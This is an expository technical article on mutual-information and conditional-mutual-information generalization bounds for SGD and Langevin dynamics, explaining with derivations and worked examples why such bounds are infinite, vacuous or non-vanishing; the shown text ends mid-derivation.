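# Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD and Langevin Dynamics: Why They Are Loose and When They Fail to Vanish

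## The generalization gap and the mutual-information bound

Machine learning fits a model to a finite sample of examples, in the hope that the model will also do well on new examples. Generalization theory is the search for mathematical guarantees that it will. An information-theoretic generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, based on how much information the trained model contains about its training examples. A model that contains little information about them cannot have closely fit their random quirks.

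The mutual-information bound took its present form between 2015 and 2017, and researchers soon applied it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method used to train most neural networks. SGD's final weights often reveal so much about the training data that the bound is infinite. Adding Gaussian noise at every training step makes the bound finite, but it can still be far larger than the true generalization gap. In some problems it stays above a fixed positive constant no matter how much data the algorithm gets.

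### Training loss, population loss and SGD

Let the training sample $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consist of $n$ examples that come independently from an unknown distribution $\mu$. The model has $d$ adjustable numbers, its weights $w$, and a loss $\ell(w,z)$ scores how badly the model with weights $w$ handles the example $z$. For a classifier the loss might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages of this loss matter:

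$$L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,Z_i),\qquad L_\mu(w)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mu}\big[\ell(w,Z)\big].$$

$L_S$ is the training loss, which anyone with the sample can compute. $L_\mu$ is the population loss, the expected loss on a fresh example, which nobody can compute because $\mu$ is unknown. A learning algorithm looks at $S$ and returns weights $W$, usually with some randomness of its own. The generalization gap is the expected difference,

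$$\text{gap}=\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over both the sample and the algorithm's randomness. For weights fixed in advance the gap is zero, since the training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the population loss. It opens up only because $W$ depends on $S$. A small gap is not success in itself: an algorithm that returns the same weights whatever the data has no gap and learns nothing.

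SGD starts from some $W_0$ and repeats one operation $T$ times. It picks an example $Z_{i_t}$ from the sample (or a small batch of them) and moves the weights a little way against the gradient of the loss there:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_w\ell(W_{t-1},Z_{i_t}).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, study updates of this form with independent Gaussian noise added at each step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the best-known example. They assume that no update direction is longer than a constant $L$. For gradients, this holds when the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that $|\ell(w,z)-\ell(w',z)|\le L\|w-w'\|$ for all $w$, $w'$ and $z$.

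### Why counting parameters is not enough

Older theory bounds the gap for every model in a class at once, so the bound grows with the size of the class. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the crudest version. If a computer stores each of $d$ parameters in 64 bits, at most $2^{64d}$ distinct models exist, and the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{64d\log 2/n}$. This bound is useless when $d$ is much larger than $n$, as it often is for neural networks.

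A more precise way of counting would not have made the approach work. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without regularizers such as weight decay, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When they retrained it with random training labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing achieves. The gap grew from 14 to 90 percentage points, although the architecture, parameter count and optimizer were the same.

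Any bound built only from those ingredients must allow for the 90-point gap, so it is useless for the 14-point gap. This problem affects bounds based on VC dimension, which is how many examples a class of models can label in every possible way. It also affects bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels and is close to its maximum here. Uniform stability, the most that swapping one training example can change the loss, depends on the algorithm, but it is a worst case over all data sets and ignores how the labels arose.

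*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly concludes from the experiment only that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks fail to generalize. It is still a puzzle how a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) begins with that question and the same results.

### KL divergence and mutual information

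What the experiment calls for is a quantity that changes when the labels change. Mutual information is one, and its definition rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate the definition with dice. Let $P$ be a fair die and $Q$ a loaded die that shows only 2, 4 and 6, each a third of the time.

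$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\log\frac{1/3}{1/6}=\log 2\approx 0.69,\qquad D(P\,\|\,Q)=\infty.$$

The second value is infinite because the fair die gives positive probability to odd numbers and the loaded die gives them none. A single odd throw rules out the loaded die, but the fair die remains possible after any number of even throws.

The mutual information between weights and sample is the KL divergence from their actual joint distribution to the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

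$$I(W;S)=D\big(P_{W,S}\,\big\|\,P_W\otimes P_S\big).$$

On the right, $P_W\otimes P_S$ pairs the weights from one training run with an independent sample. $I(W;S)$ is zero exactly when the weights are independent of the data. Suppose the sample is one toss of a fair coin. An algorithm that outputs the toss has $I(W;S)=\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats. If it reverses the toss a quarter of the time, $I(W;S)$ falls to about 0.13 nats. A modest amount of noise thus removes most of the information in this example, and the hope behind adding noise to SGD is that it will do the same there.

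### The bound and its proof

The inequality comes from a statistics problem studied by Russo and Zou (2015) in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*. An analyst picks which of $m$ statistics to report after seeing the data, so the reported value tends to be too extreme. Russo and Zou proved that its bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $\sigma$ limits the spread of each statistic and $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the values of the statistics. If the analyst chooses in advance, $I=0$ and there is no bias. If the analyst reports the largest of $m$ independent Gaussian values, $I=\log m$ and the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ approaches the true bias as $m$ grows, so no general inequality of this form can have a smaller constant.

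Training is the same kind of selection. The candidate weights are the menu, their training losses are the statistics, and the learning algorithm picks an item after looking. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result from finite menus to continuous ones and stated it in terms of $I(W;S)$, which is often easier to handle. Their theorem needs the loss to be $R$-sub-Gaussian. For a random quantity $X$, this means that every real number $\lambda$ satisfies

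$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]\le\exp\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb E[X]+\tfrac12\lambda^2R^2\Big),$$

so that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. A loss with values between $a$ and $b$ always satisfies this with $R=(b-a)/2$, hence with $R=1/2$ for losses between 0 and 1. If $\ell(w,Z)$ is $R$-sub-Gaussian for every $w$, then

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2\,I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

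The proof is short and worth having in full, because variants of it turn up throughout the subject; Hellström et al. (2025), in *Generalization Bounds*, stress how many proofs in the area share a modular structure. It begins with the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula for KL divergence. For any function $f$ for which the terms are finite,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_Q[f]-\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{f}\big].$$

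*Information-Theoretic Analysis for Generalization of Learning Algorithms* (Wang, 2023) proves this inequality by reweighting $P$ by $e^f$ and normalizing to get a new distribution $P_f$. The left side minus the right side equals $D(Q\|P_f)$, which is a KL divergence and so is never negative.

Now take $Q$ to be the joint distribution of weights and sample, $P$ the unrelated pairing, and $f=\lambda\,(L_\mu(W)-L_S(W))$ with $\lambda>0$. The left side becomes $I(W;S)$ and the first term on the right becomes $\lambda$ times the gap. Writing $S'$ for a sample independent of $W$,

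$$\lambda\cdot\text{gap}\ \le\ I(W;S)+\log\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(L_\mu(W)-L_{S'}(W))}.$$

The last term no longer involves any overfitting, since $S'$ had no influence on $W$. For each fixed $w$, $L_{S'}(w)$ is an average of $n$ independent $R$-sub-Gaussian losses, which makes it $R/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian around $L_\mu(w)$. The logarithm is therefore at most $\lambda^2R^2/(2n)$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

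$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \frac{I(W;S)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda R^2}{2n}.$$

The choice $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\,I(W;S)}/R$ minimizes the right side and yields the theorem. Negative values of $\lambda$ give the same limit on $-\text{gap}$.

Xu and Raginsky's original proof applies the variational formula to the training loss alone. The derivation above follows Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues in applying it to the gap, which is safer because the gap averages to zero for every fixed $w$, whereas the population loss can vary with $W$ and add spread that $R/\sqrt n$ does not cover.

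The theorem bounds the average gap, so overfitting on some samples can cancel underfitting on others. Xu and Raginsky showed that the mean absolute gap, which rules out this cancellation, obeys the same bound with $I(W;S)+\log 2$ in place of $I(W;S)$. Their guarantee for individual runs needs more samples, because the sample size contains the term $I(W;S)/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability.

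### Nats per training example

What counts in the bound is the ratio $I(W;S)/n$, the information in the weights per training example. For a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is $\sqrt{I(W;S)/(2n)}$. With $n=50{,}000$, as in CIFAR10, it comes to this:

| $I(W;S)$ in nats | Nats per example | Bound on the gap | The same information in 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 11 |
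| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 113 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 2,254 |
| 73 million | 1,463 | 27 | 1,649,402 |

The bottom row applies parameter counting to the network of Zhang and colleagues. Weights that can take only $k$ values satisfy $I(W;S)\le\log k$, as Xu and Raginsky note, so the count is an upper bound on the mutual information and the theorem can only improve on it. But to certify a gap of two percentage points, the network's 1.6 million parameters must together contain less information about the training set than one of them could store. Because the bound scales with the square root of the mutual information, halving the bound requires cutting the information to a quarter.

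This quantity was appealing because, unlike a parameter count, it depends on what the algorithm does with the data at hand. In Xu and Raginsky's words, it depends on "all ingredients of the learning problem", including the data distribution. Given the 50,000 images and a network that fits their random labels perfectly, one can recover every label. Each label is one of ten equally likely values, so it carries $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats. The weights therefore contain at least 115,000 nats of information about the sample, and the bound is at least 1.07. Any valid bound must be at least 0.90 here, because that is the true gap. With the real labels, this argument gives no such lower bound, because the images already largely determine the labels. However, it doesn't show that the information is small, and for the weights SGD returns, the information is often infinite.

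Some algorithms limit the mutual information by design. The Gibbs algorithm draws its weights from a distribution proportional to a fixed base density times $e^{-\beta L_S(w)}$, where a larger inverse temperature $\beta$ favors weights with lower training loss more strongly. Xu and Raginsky bound its mutual information by $2\beta$ for losses between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most $\sqrt{\beta/n}$. With $\beta=500$ and $n=50{,}000$, this bound is 0.1. A more direct argument, which they quote from earlier work, gives a bound of $\beta/(2n)$, or 0.005.

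The factor of twenty comes from the estimate $2\beta$, not from the theorem. A short calculation with the Gibbs density shows that $I(W;S)\le\beta\cdot\text{gap}$, and substituting this into the theorem recovers exactly $\beta/(2n)$. A loose bound may therefore come from the inequality or from a poor estimate of the mutual information, and this distinction is important for noisy versions of SGD.

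### Vacuous bounds and non-vanishing bounds

A bound can fall short in two different ways. It is vacuous at a given sample size if it is no better than the trivial bound, such as a bound of 3 on a loss that never exceeds 1. It is non-vanishing if it stays above some positive constant as the sample grows, even where the true gap tends to zero.

A bound can be vacuous without failing to vanish, and vice versa. Suppose the weights carry a million nats of information about the sample, whatever its size. The bound is 3.2 at $n=50{,}000$, which is vacuous, but it falls to 0.1 at 50 million examples and keeps falling. If the weights instead carry 0.02 nats per training example, the bound is 0.1 at every sample size, so it is never vacuous but does not improve with more data. For a bounded loss, the Xu–Raginsky bound vanishes exactly when $I(W;S)$ grows more slowly than $n$. More data or a sharper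 estimate of the information may repair a vacuous bound. But if the information grows in proportion to $n$ while the true gap shrinks, neither will make the bound vanish, and the inequality is unsuitable for that algorithm on that problem.

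## Why the weights returned by SGD reveal too much

Plain SGD has very little randomness of its own. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard setup, in which the initial weights are drawn from a distribution and both they and the choice of minibatches are independent of the data. If the initial weights are fixed, only the order of the minibatches is random. With one example per step there are at most $n^T$ orders, so on a given sample SGD can return at most $n^T$ different weight vectors. Across fresh samples from a continuous distribution, however, the final weights usually vary continuously, and each particular vector has probability zero.

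Let $A(S)$ be the finite set of weight vectors that SGD can return on the sample $S$. Mutual information compares two ways of pairing weights with samples, and they give this set opposite probabilities:

$$P_{W,S}\big(W\in A(S)\big)=1,\qquad (P_W\otimes P_S)\big(W\in A(S)\big)=0.$$

Under the joint distribution, the weights come from a run on $S$, so they must lie in $A(S)$. Under the product distribution, they come from a run on some other sample, and the chance that they land in $A(S)$, a finite set of points in a continuum, is zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is $I(W;S)$, is therefore infinite, as with the fair die and the loaded one, and the Xu–Raginsky bound puts no limit on the gap. In principle, anyone with the weights and a candidate sample could check whether the weights came from that sample by rerunning SGD in every order and looking for an exact match.

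In practice, even the minibatch order is often not random. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that people usually fix the random seed, which leaves a single weight vector per sample and makes the KL divergences infinite. Partohaghighi's *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) still gives this near-determinism as the reason the bound is hard to apply directly to SGD.

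The mutual information between the weights and the training data can be infinite even when the algorithm memorizes little. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, attribute this to the infinite information carried by a single data point from a continuous distribution. For example, an algorithm that returns its first training example as its weights and ignores the rest has infinite mutual information. But for a loss between 0 and 1, its generalization gap is at most $1/n$, because only one of the $n$ training losses can be biased.

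Some kinds of randomness also leave the mutual information infinite. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, study an algorithm that picks the direction in the plane that best fits a sample of Gaussian points. Its gap is $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$. If it instead returns this direction only 5% of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise, the gap falls to a twentieth of that. The mutual information is still infinite, because given the sample, one exact direction has a probability of 5%. Noise has to spread out the output on every run to make the information finite.

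The same failure affects some very simple learning problems, such as classifying numbers by whether they exceed a cutoff. Steinke and Zakynthinou recount an earlier theorem about any algorithm that always returns a cutoff consistent with its training data. For some data distribution, its mutual information is at least of order $\log\log|\mathcal Z|/n^2$, where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of possible data values, so it grows without limit as that number increases. Yet the class of cutoffs has VC dimension 1, and the older theory based on counting guarantees that all such algorithms generalize well.

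### SGD that computes an average

A small example makes it possible to compare the infinite bound with the true gap. Let the loss be $\|w-z\|^2$, whose gradient is $2(w-z)$, and let SGD go through the sample once with step size $\eta_t=1/(2t)$. Each update then moves the weights a fraction $1/t$ of the way towards the next example:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\frac1t\,(Z_t-W_{t-1}).$$

The first step lands exactly on $Z_1$, wherever SGD started. The second lands halfway between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and after $n$ steps $W_n$ is the sample mean. Expanding the squares in the definition of the gap leaves only the covariances between the output and the examples,

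$$\text{gap}=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{Cov}(W,Z_i),$$

where the covariance of two vectors means the sum over their coordinates. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the mean. If the total variance of an example is 1, each covariance is therefore $1/n$ and the gap is $2/n$. With 10,000 examples it is 0.0002. Bu and colleagues derive the same value for Gaussian data, where $I(W;S)$ is infinite because the sample determines the mean exactly.

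The information is infinite because of digits that have no detectable effect on the loss. In one dimension, the mean of 100 Gaussian examples with variance 1 typically lies about 0.1 from the true mean. Rounded to six decimal places, the sample mean carries about 12.9 nats of information about the sample, and each further decimal place adds $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats.

### Random starts and finite precision

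Neural networks normally start from random weights, often Gaussian ones, which can invalidate the argument for infinite information. If the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough, each SGD step is an invertible map of the weights, so weights that start Gaussian still have a density after any number of steps. $I(W;S)$ may then be finite, but calculating it requires the density of the final weights for every possible sample. Each density involves the determinant of the $d\times d$ derivative of the entire training run and an average over minibatch orders, and must then be compared with the mixture over all samples. This gives no usable formula for a neural network.

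The averaging example has one when SGD uses a constant step size, and it shows that finite information can still be too much. (With the steps $1/(2t)$ a random start changes nothing, since the first step erases it.) Let each update move the weight a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the next example, in one dimension, with Gaussian data of variance 1 and $W_0$ also Gaussian with variance 1. Given the sample, the only randomness left in $W_n$ is the remnant of the start, whose variance is $(1-\alpha)^{2n}$. Fresh data contribute a variance of $v=\alpha\,(1-(1-\alpha)^{2n})/(2-\alpha)$. Since everything is Gaussian,

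$$I(W;S)=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{v}{(1-\alpha)^{2n}}\right)\approx n\log\frac1{1-\alpha}+\frac12\log\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, the mutual information between the weights and the training sample approaches 0.105 nats per example. If we cap the loss at 1 when evaluating the weights, the Xu–Raginsky bound stays near 0.23 however large the sample is. This happens because the influence of the random starting point, which obscured the data, decays exponentially as SGD runs. The true generalization gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, because only the last few dozen examples noticeably affect the final weights.

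Computers store weights with finite precision, so $I(W;S)$ is finite. It is at most $H(W)$, the entropy of the weights, which measures how unpredictable they are before the sample is seen. With a fixed seed, the two are equal. But the only general limit on $H(W)$ is the total number of bits used to store the weights, so the bound again depends on the number of parameters. For the CIFAR10 network of Zhang and colleagues, even using 32 bits per parameter instead of 64 gives a generalization bound of 19.

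Real data are digital too, so $I(W;S)$ also cannot exceed the entropy of the sample. A CIFAR10 image is 3,072 bytes, so its entropy is at most about 17,000 nats. If different samples always lead to different weights, the weights determine the sample except for the order of its examples, which accounts for at most $\log n$ nats per example. The information per example then stays close to the entropy of one image however many images there are, and the bound does not vanish. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same two outcomes for the hidden layers of a deterministic network with common activation functions. The mutual information between an input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs it is a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters, so it is no use for studying what training does.

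### The information about each single example

In the averaging example, all the examples together determine the weights exactly, but each of them alone has little effect. The individual-sample bound of Bu and colleagues makes use of this:

$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2R^2\,I(W;Z_i)}.$$

To prove it, they write the gap as an average of $n$ terms, one for each training example, and apply the Xu–Raginsky theorem to each term with a sample size of one. The result is never worse than the original bound. By the chain rule, $I(W;S)$ is the sum over $i$ of the information that the weights give about $Z_i$ when $Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1}$ are already known. Because the examples are independent, knowing the earlier ones cannot make the weights less informative about $Z_i$. So $I(W;S)\ge\sum_i I(W;Z_i)$, and since the square root is concave, the average of the terms $\sqrt{I(W;Z_i)}$ is at most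 $\sqrt{I(W;S)/n}$.

For the mean of Gaussian data in one dimension, the difference is as large as it could be:

$$I(W;Z_i)=\frac12\log\frac{n}{n-1}\approx\frac1{2n}.$$

The mean alone reveals very little about $Z_i$, because the other $n-1$ examples act as noise, but someone who also has those examples can work out $Z_i$ exactly. The $n$ terms $I(W;Z_i)$ add up to about half a nat, whereas $I(W;S)$ is infinite.

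Bu and colleagues also had to relax the sub-Gaussian condition, because the squared loss varies more and more as $w$ moves away from the data and no single $R$ works for every $w$. They limit its variation only for weights and a fresh example drawn independently from their actual distributions. At variance 1 their bound on the gap is

$$\frac{n+1}{n}\sqrt{2\log\frac n{n-1}}\approx\sqrt{\frac2n}.$$

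With 100 examples, the bound is 0.14 and the true gap is 0.02. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.014 and the gap is 0.0002. The bound vanishes, but at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so the ratio between bound and gap keeps growing. The bound is tighter for the version with a constant step and a capped loss. In that version, the information about an example decays exponentially with its age, and for $\alpha=0.1$ the individual-sample bound is about $2.2/n$.

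Neither calculation works for SGD on a network. Finding $I(W;Z_i)$ requires the distribution of all $d$ weights when one example is fixed and the other $n-1$ are random, and each draw from that distribution takes a full training run on fresh data. Bu and colleagues obtain a computable bound for SGLD, but it relies on the noise that SGLD adds. $I(W;Z_i)$ can also be infinite. The algorithm that returns $Z_1$ has $I(W;Z_1)=\infty$, so its individual-sample bound is infinite too.

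In practice there is only one data set, so we can measure an example's information with the rest of the sample held fixed. That information is again infinite for a deterministic algorithm, which returns one exact vector with the example and another without it. *On information captured by neural networks* avoids this by adding Gaussian noise to both vectors before comparing them. The resulting measure depends on the distance between the two weight vectors relative to the scale of the noise. It is useful for ranking examples by their influence, but its value depends on the noise that the analyst picks.

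### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou replace the task of reconstructing the training data with the easier one of recognizing them. Draw $2n$ independent examples and arrange them in $n$ pairs, $\tilde Z$. For each pair, a fair coin $U_i$ decides which member goes into the training sample. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the weights give about the coins to someone who can see all the pairs:

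$$\text{CMI}=I(W;U\mid\tilde Z),\qquad |\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{CMI}}{n}}\ \text{ for a loss between 0 and 1.}$$

Each coin has an entropy of only $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, however many digits the examples have, so CMI is at most $n\log2$. The algorithm that returns its first example now has a CMI of $\log 2$, and its bound, $\sqrt{2\log 2/n}$, vanishes as $n$ grows. More generally, if the output depends on only $k$ selected training examples, the CMI is at most $k\log(2n)$.

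SGD uses all of its examples. Given the pairs, there are $2^n$ possible training samples, and with a fixed start each leads to a finite set of weight vectors. If no vector belongs to two of these sets, the weights reveal every coin. This is certainly so for the sample mean: with continuous data, two different selections have the same mean with probability zero. Its CMI is therefore exactly $n\log2$, and for a loss capped at 1 the bound is

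$$\sqrt{2\log2}\approx1.18$$

at every sample size. CMI has turned an infinite bound into a finite one, but the finite one is vacuous and does not vanish.

Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that their bounds become non-vacuous as soon as CMI falls below its maximum, $n\log2$. However, this inequality drops below 1 only when CMI is less than $n/2$, or 72% of the maximum. They also prove a version for models that fit their training data well, in which the expected population loss is at most twice the expected training loss plus $3\,\text{CMI}/n$. When CMI is at its maximum, the last term is 2.08, so this version is vacuous too. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) recall in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that researchers nevertheless thought for some years that CMI had fixed the main defect of mutual-information bounds, until others proved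 that CMI bounds can fail on convex problems.

### How much trained networks store

Several groups have tried to measure how much information the weights of a trained network actually contain, which the arguments above do not show. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style language models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains exactly 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing something about it. If the model gives the sequence probability $p$, a compressor can use the model to encode it in $-\log_2p$ bits. Morris and colleagues counted the difference between 704 bits and this length as the amount memorized. As the data set grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per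 parameter. Storing the weights with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The figure depends on the setting. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters and found 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps of fine-tuning and 3.95 after 256,000. LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, held 2.0 to 3.4. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, obtained about 0.785 for small transformers that memorized random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger sets. They tuned training much more thoroughly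 than earlier groups and showed that lighter tuning changes how the required model size grows with the number of facts.

These numbers are lower limits on $I(W;S)$. Compressing the sample with the model's own predictions is one way of extracting information from the weights, and there may be better ones. On average the compressed length cannot be less than $H(S\mid W)$, the uncertainty about the sample that remains once the weights are available, so

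$$H(S)-\mathbb E[\text{compressed length}]\ \le\ H(S)-H(S\mid W)=I(W;S).$$

A generalization bound needs an upper limit on the information in the weights, and the plateau at 3.6 bits per parameter does not supply one. Even if it did, the limit would be too high to be useful. The CIFAR10 network of Zhang and colleagues would hold 4.1 million nats at that rate, or 82 per image, and the bound on its generalization gap would be 6.4.

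The averaging example shows how much such a measurement can miss. Take Gaussian data with variance 1 in one dimension, and encode the sample using a Gaussian centered at the sample mean $W$ instead of the true mean $m$. The saving is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(Z_i-m)^2-(Z_i-W)^2\Big]=\frac n2\,(W-m)^2,$$

which averages half a nat for the entire sample. $I(W;S)$ is infinite. The compressor benefits from the weights only insofar as they improve predictions, so the information in the later decimal places of $W$ goes uncounted.

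Morris and colleagues define memorization as mutual information, then switch to compression because one trained model and one data set are not enough to estimate the probabilities in the definition. For real text, they subtract whatever a reference model trained on more data can also predict, and call the rest unintended memorization. This is the part relevant to $I(W;S)$, which is defined for a fixed data distribution and so counts only what is specific to the sample. For a given model, unintended memorization per example decreases as the training set grows. The amount of example-specific information also depends on the training method. When Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much of it as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from scores given to the model's own answers.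 Both results suggest that the information useful for prediction behaves much as $I(W;S)$ would need to behave for the bounds to be useful.

Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell training examples from fresh ones, is close to the task behind CMI. Morris and colleagues used an attack that labels an example as a training example if its loss is low. Against a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 171 million training sequences, the attack's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A successful attack would prove that CMI is large, but CMI can also be large when an attack fails. For example, the same attack would be nearly useless against the sample mean, because the average losses on training and fresh examples differ by only $2/n$, but comparing the exact mean with all $2^n$ candidates would recover every coin.

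## How Gaussian noise at each step limits the information

Gaussian noise blurs the later decimal places of the weights, which can otherwise give away the training sample. SGLD adds fresh noise at every step:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t\,g_t+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2I_d),\qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{2\eta_t}{\beta}.$$

Here $B_t$ is the example or minibatch that the algorithm uses at step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on $B_t$ at the weights $W_{t-1}$. The noise $\xi_t$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. A large inverse temperature $\beta$ means little noise.

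Welling and Teh (2011) introduced the method in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that combines a prior with the likelihood of the data. Their step size multiplies a gradient summed over the whole sample, so rewriting their update in terms of the average loss gives $\beta=n$. The natural Bayesian setting for 50,000 examples is therefore $\beta=50{,}000$.

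The noise also lets us calculate a bound on $I(W;S)$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit Pensia and colleagues with noticing that two standard properties of mutual information, used together, suit iterative algorithms.

### From the whole path to single steps

Pensia and colleagues start by bounding the information in the whole path of weights, $W_1,\dots,W_T$. Anyone who has the path also has its last point, so

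$$I(W_T;S)\le I(W_1,\dots,W_T;S).$$

They then replace the sample with the sequence of minibatches $B_1,\dots,B_T$. The sample influences the weights only through these minibatches, so the path reveals at least as much about them as about the sample:

$$I(W_1,\dots,W_T;S)\le I(W_1,\dots,W_T;B_1,\dots,B_T).$$

Both replacements increase the quantity to be bounded, but the chain rule can now split it into one term per step:

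$$I(W_1,\dots,W_T;B_1,\dots,B_T)=\sum_{t=1}^T I(W_t;B_1,\dots,B_T\mid W_1,\dots,W_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the information that $W_t$ adds when the earlier weights are already known. Those weights include the step's starting point, so the only new information comes from the gradient step, which the noise partly hides. The term is therefore at most $I(W_t;B_t\mid W_{t-1})$. Pensia and colleagues state this as an equality, but in general it is an inequality, because the earlier weights can carry information about which examples are in the sample and so about $B_t$. The proof needs only the upper bound.

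### One step as a noisy channel

A single step resembles a transmission over a noisy line. The message is $-\eta_tg_t$, the line adds $\xi_t$, and the receiver sees the sum. The information that gets through is the entropy of the sum minus the entropy of the noise alone:

$$I(W_t;B_t\mid W_{t-1})=h(\xi_t-\eta_tg_t\mid W_{t-1})-h(\xi_t),$$

where $h(X)=-\mathbb E\log p(X)$ is the entropy of a variable with density $p$. A Gaussian vector with variance $v$ in each of $d$ coordinates has entropy $\frac d2\log(2\pi e v)$, which gives the second term at once, with $v=\sigma_t^2$.

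The first term depends on the unknown distribution of the gradients, but their length is enough to limit it. Suppose that no gradient is longer than $L$. The noise is independent of the gradient and averages to zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is at most $\eta_t^2L^2+d\sigma_t^2$. Among all distributions with that expected squared length, the Gaussian with equal variance in every coordinate has the largest entropy, and its variance per coordinate is $\sigma_t^2+\eta_t^2L^2/d$. Subtracting the two entropies gives

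$$I(W_t;B_t\mid W_{t-1})\le\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{d\,\sigma_t^2}\right)\le\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

where the last step uses $\log(1+x)\le x$. Adding up the steps and inserting the total into the Xu–Raginsky bound yields

$$|\text{gap}|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{\sigma_t^2}}.$$

The number of weights $d$ does not appear in the formula, but it still determines how much total noise the algorithm must add. The ratio $\eta_tL/\sigma_t$ compares the length of the whole gradient step with the noise in one coordinate, because only noise along the gradient's direction can hide the step. That direction isn't known in advance, so the algorithm adds the same amount of noise in every direction, which makes the noise vector about $\sqrt d\,\sigma_t$ long.

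Another example from Pensia and colleagues limits the total length of the noise instead. If the noise is uniform in a ball of radius $\eta_t$, the information is at most $d\log(1+L)$ nats per step, or 2.4 nats per weight when $L=10$. Gaussian noise of about the same total length gives $\frac d2\log(1+L^2)$, or 2.3 nats per weight, so the shape of the noise makes little difference here. But if the noise always lies exactly on the surface of the ball, the mutual information is infinite again, because that surface has no volume.

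How much does the detour through the path cost? The averaging algorithm from the previous section allows an exact answer. Take the one-dimensional version with a constant step $\alpha$ and data of variance 1, but start from a fixed weight and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ after each update. Each step brings in variance $\alpha^2$ from the new example and $\sigma^2$ from the noise. Later steps shrink both contributions by the same factor, so their ratio in the final weight is $\alpha^2/\sigma^2$ for every sample size, and

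$$I(W_n;S)=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

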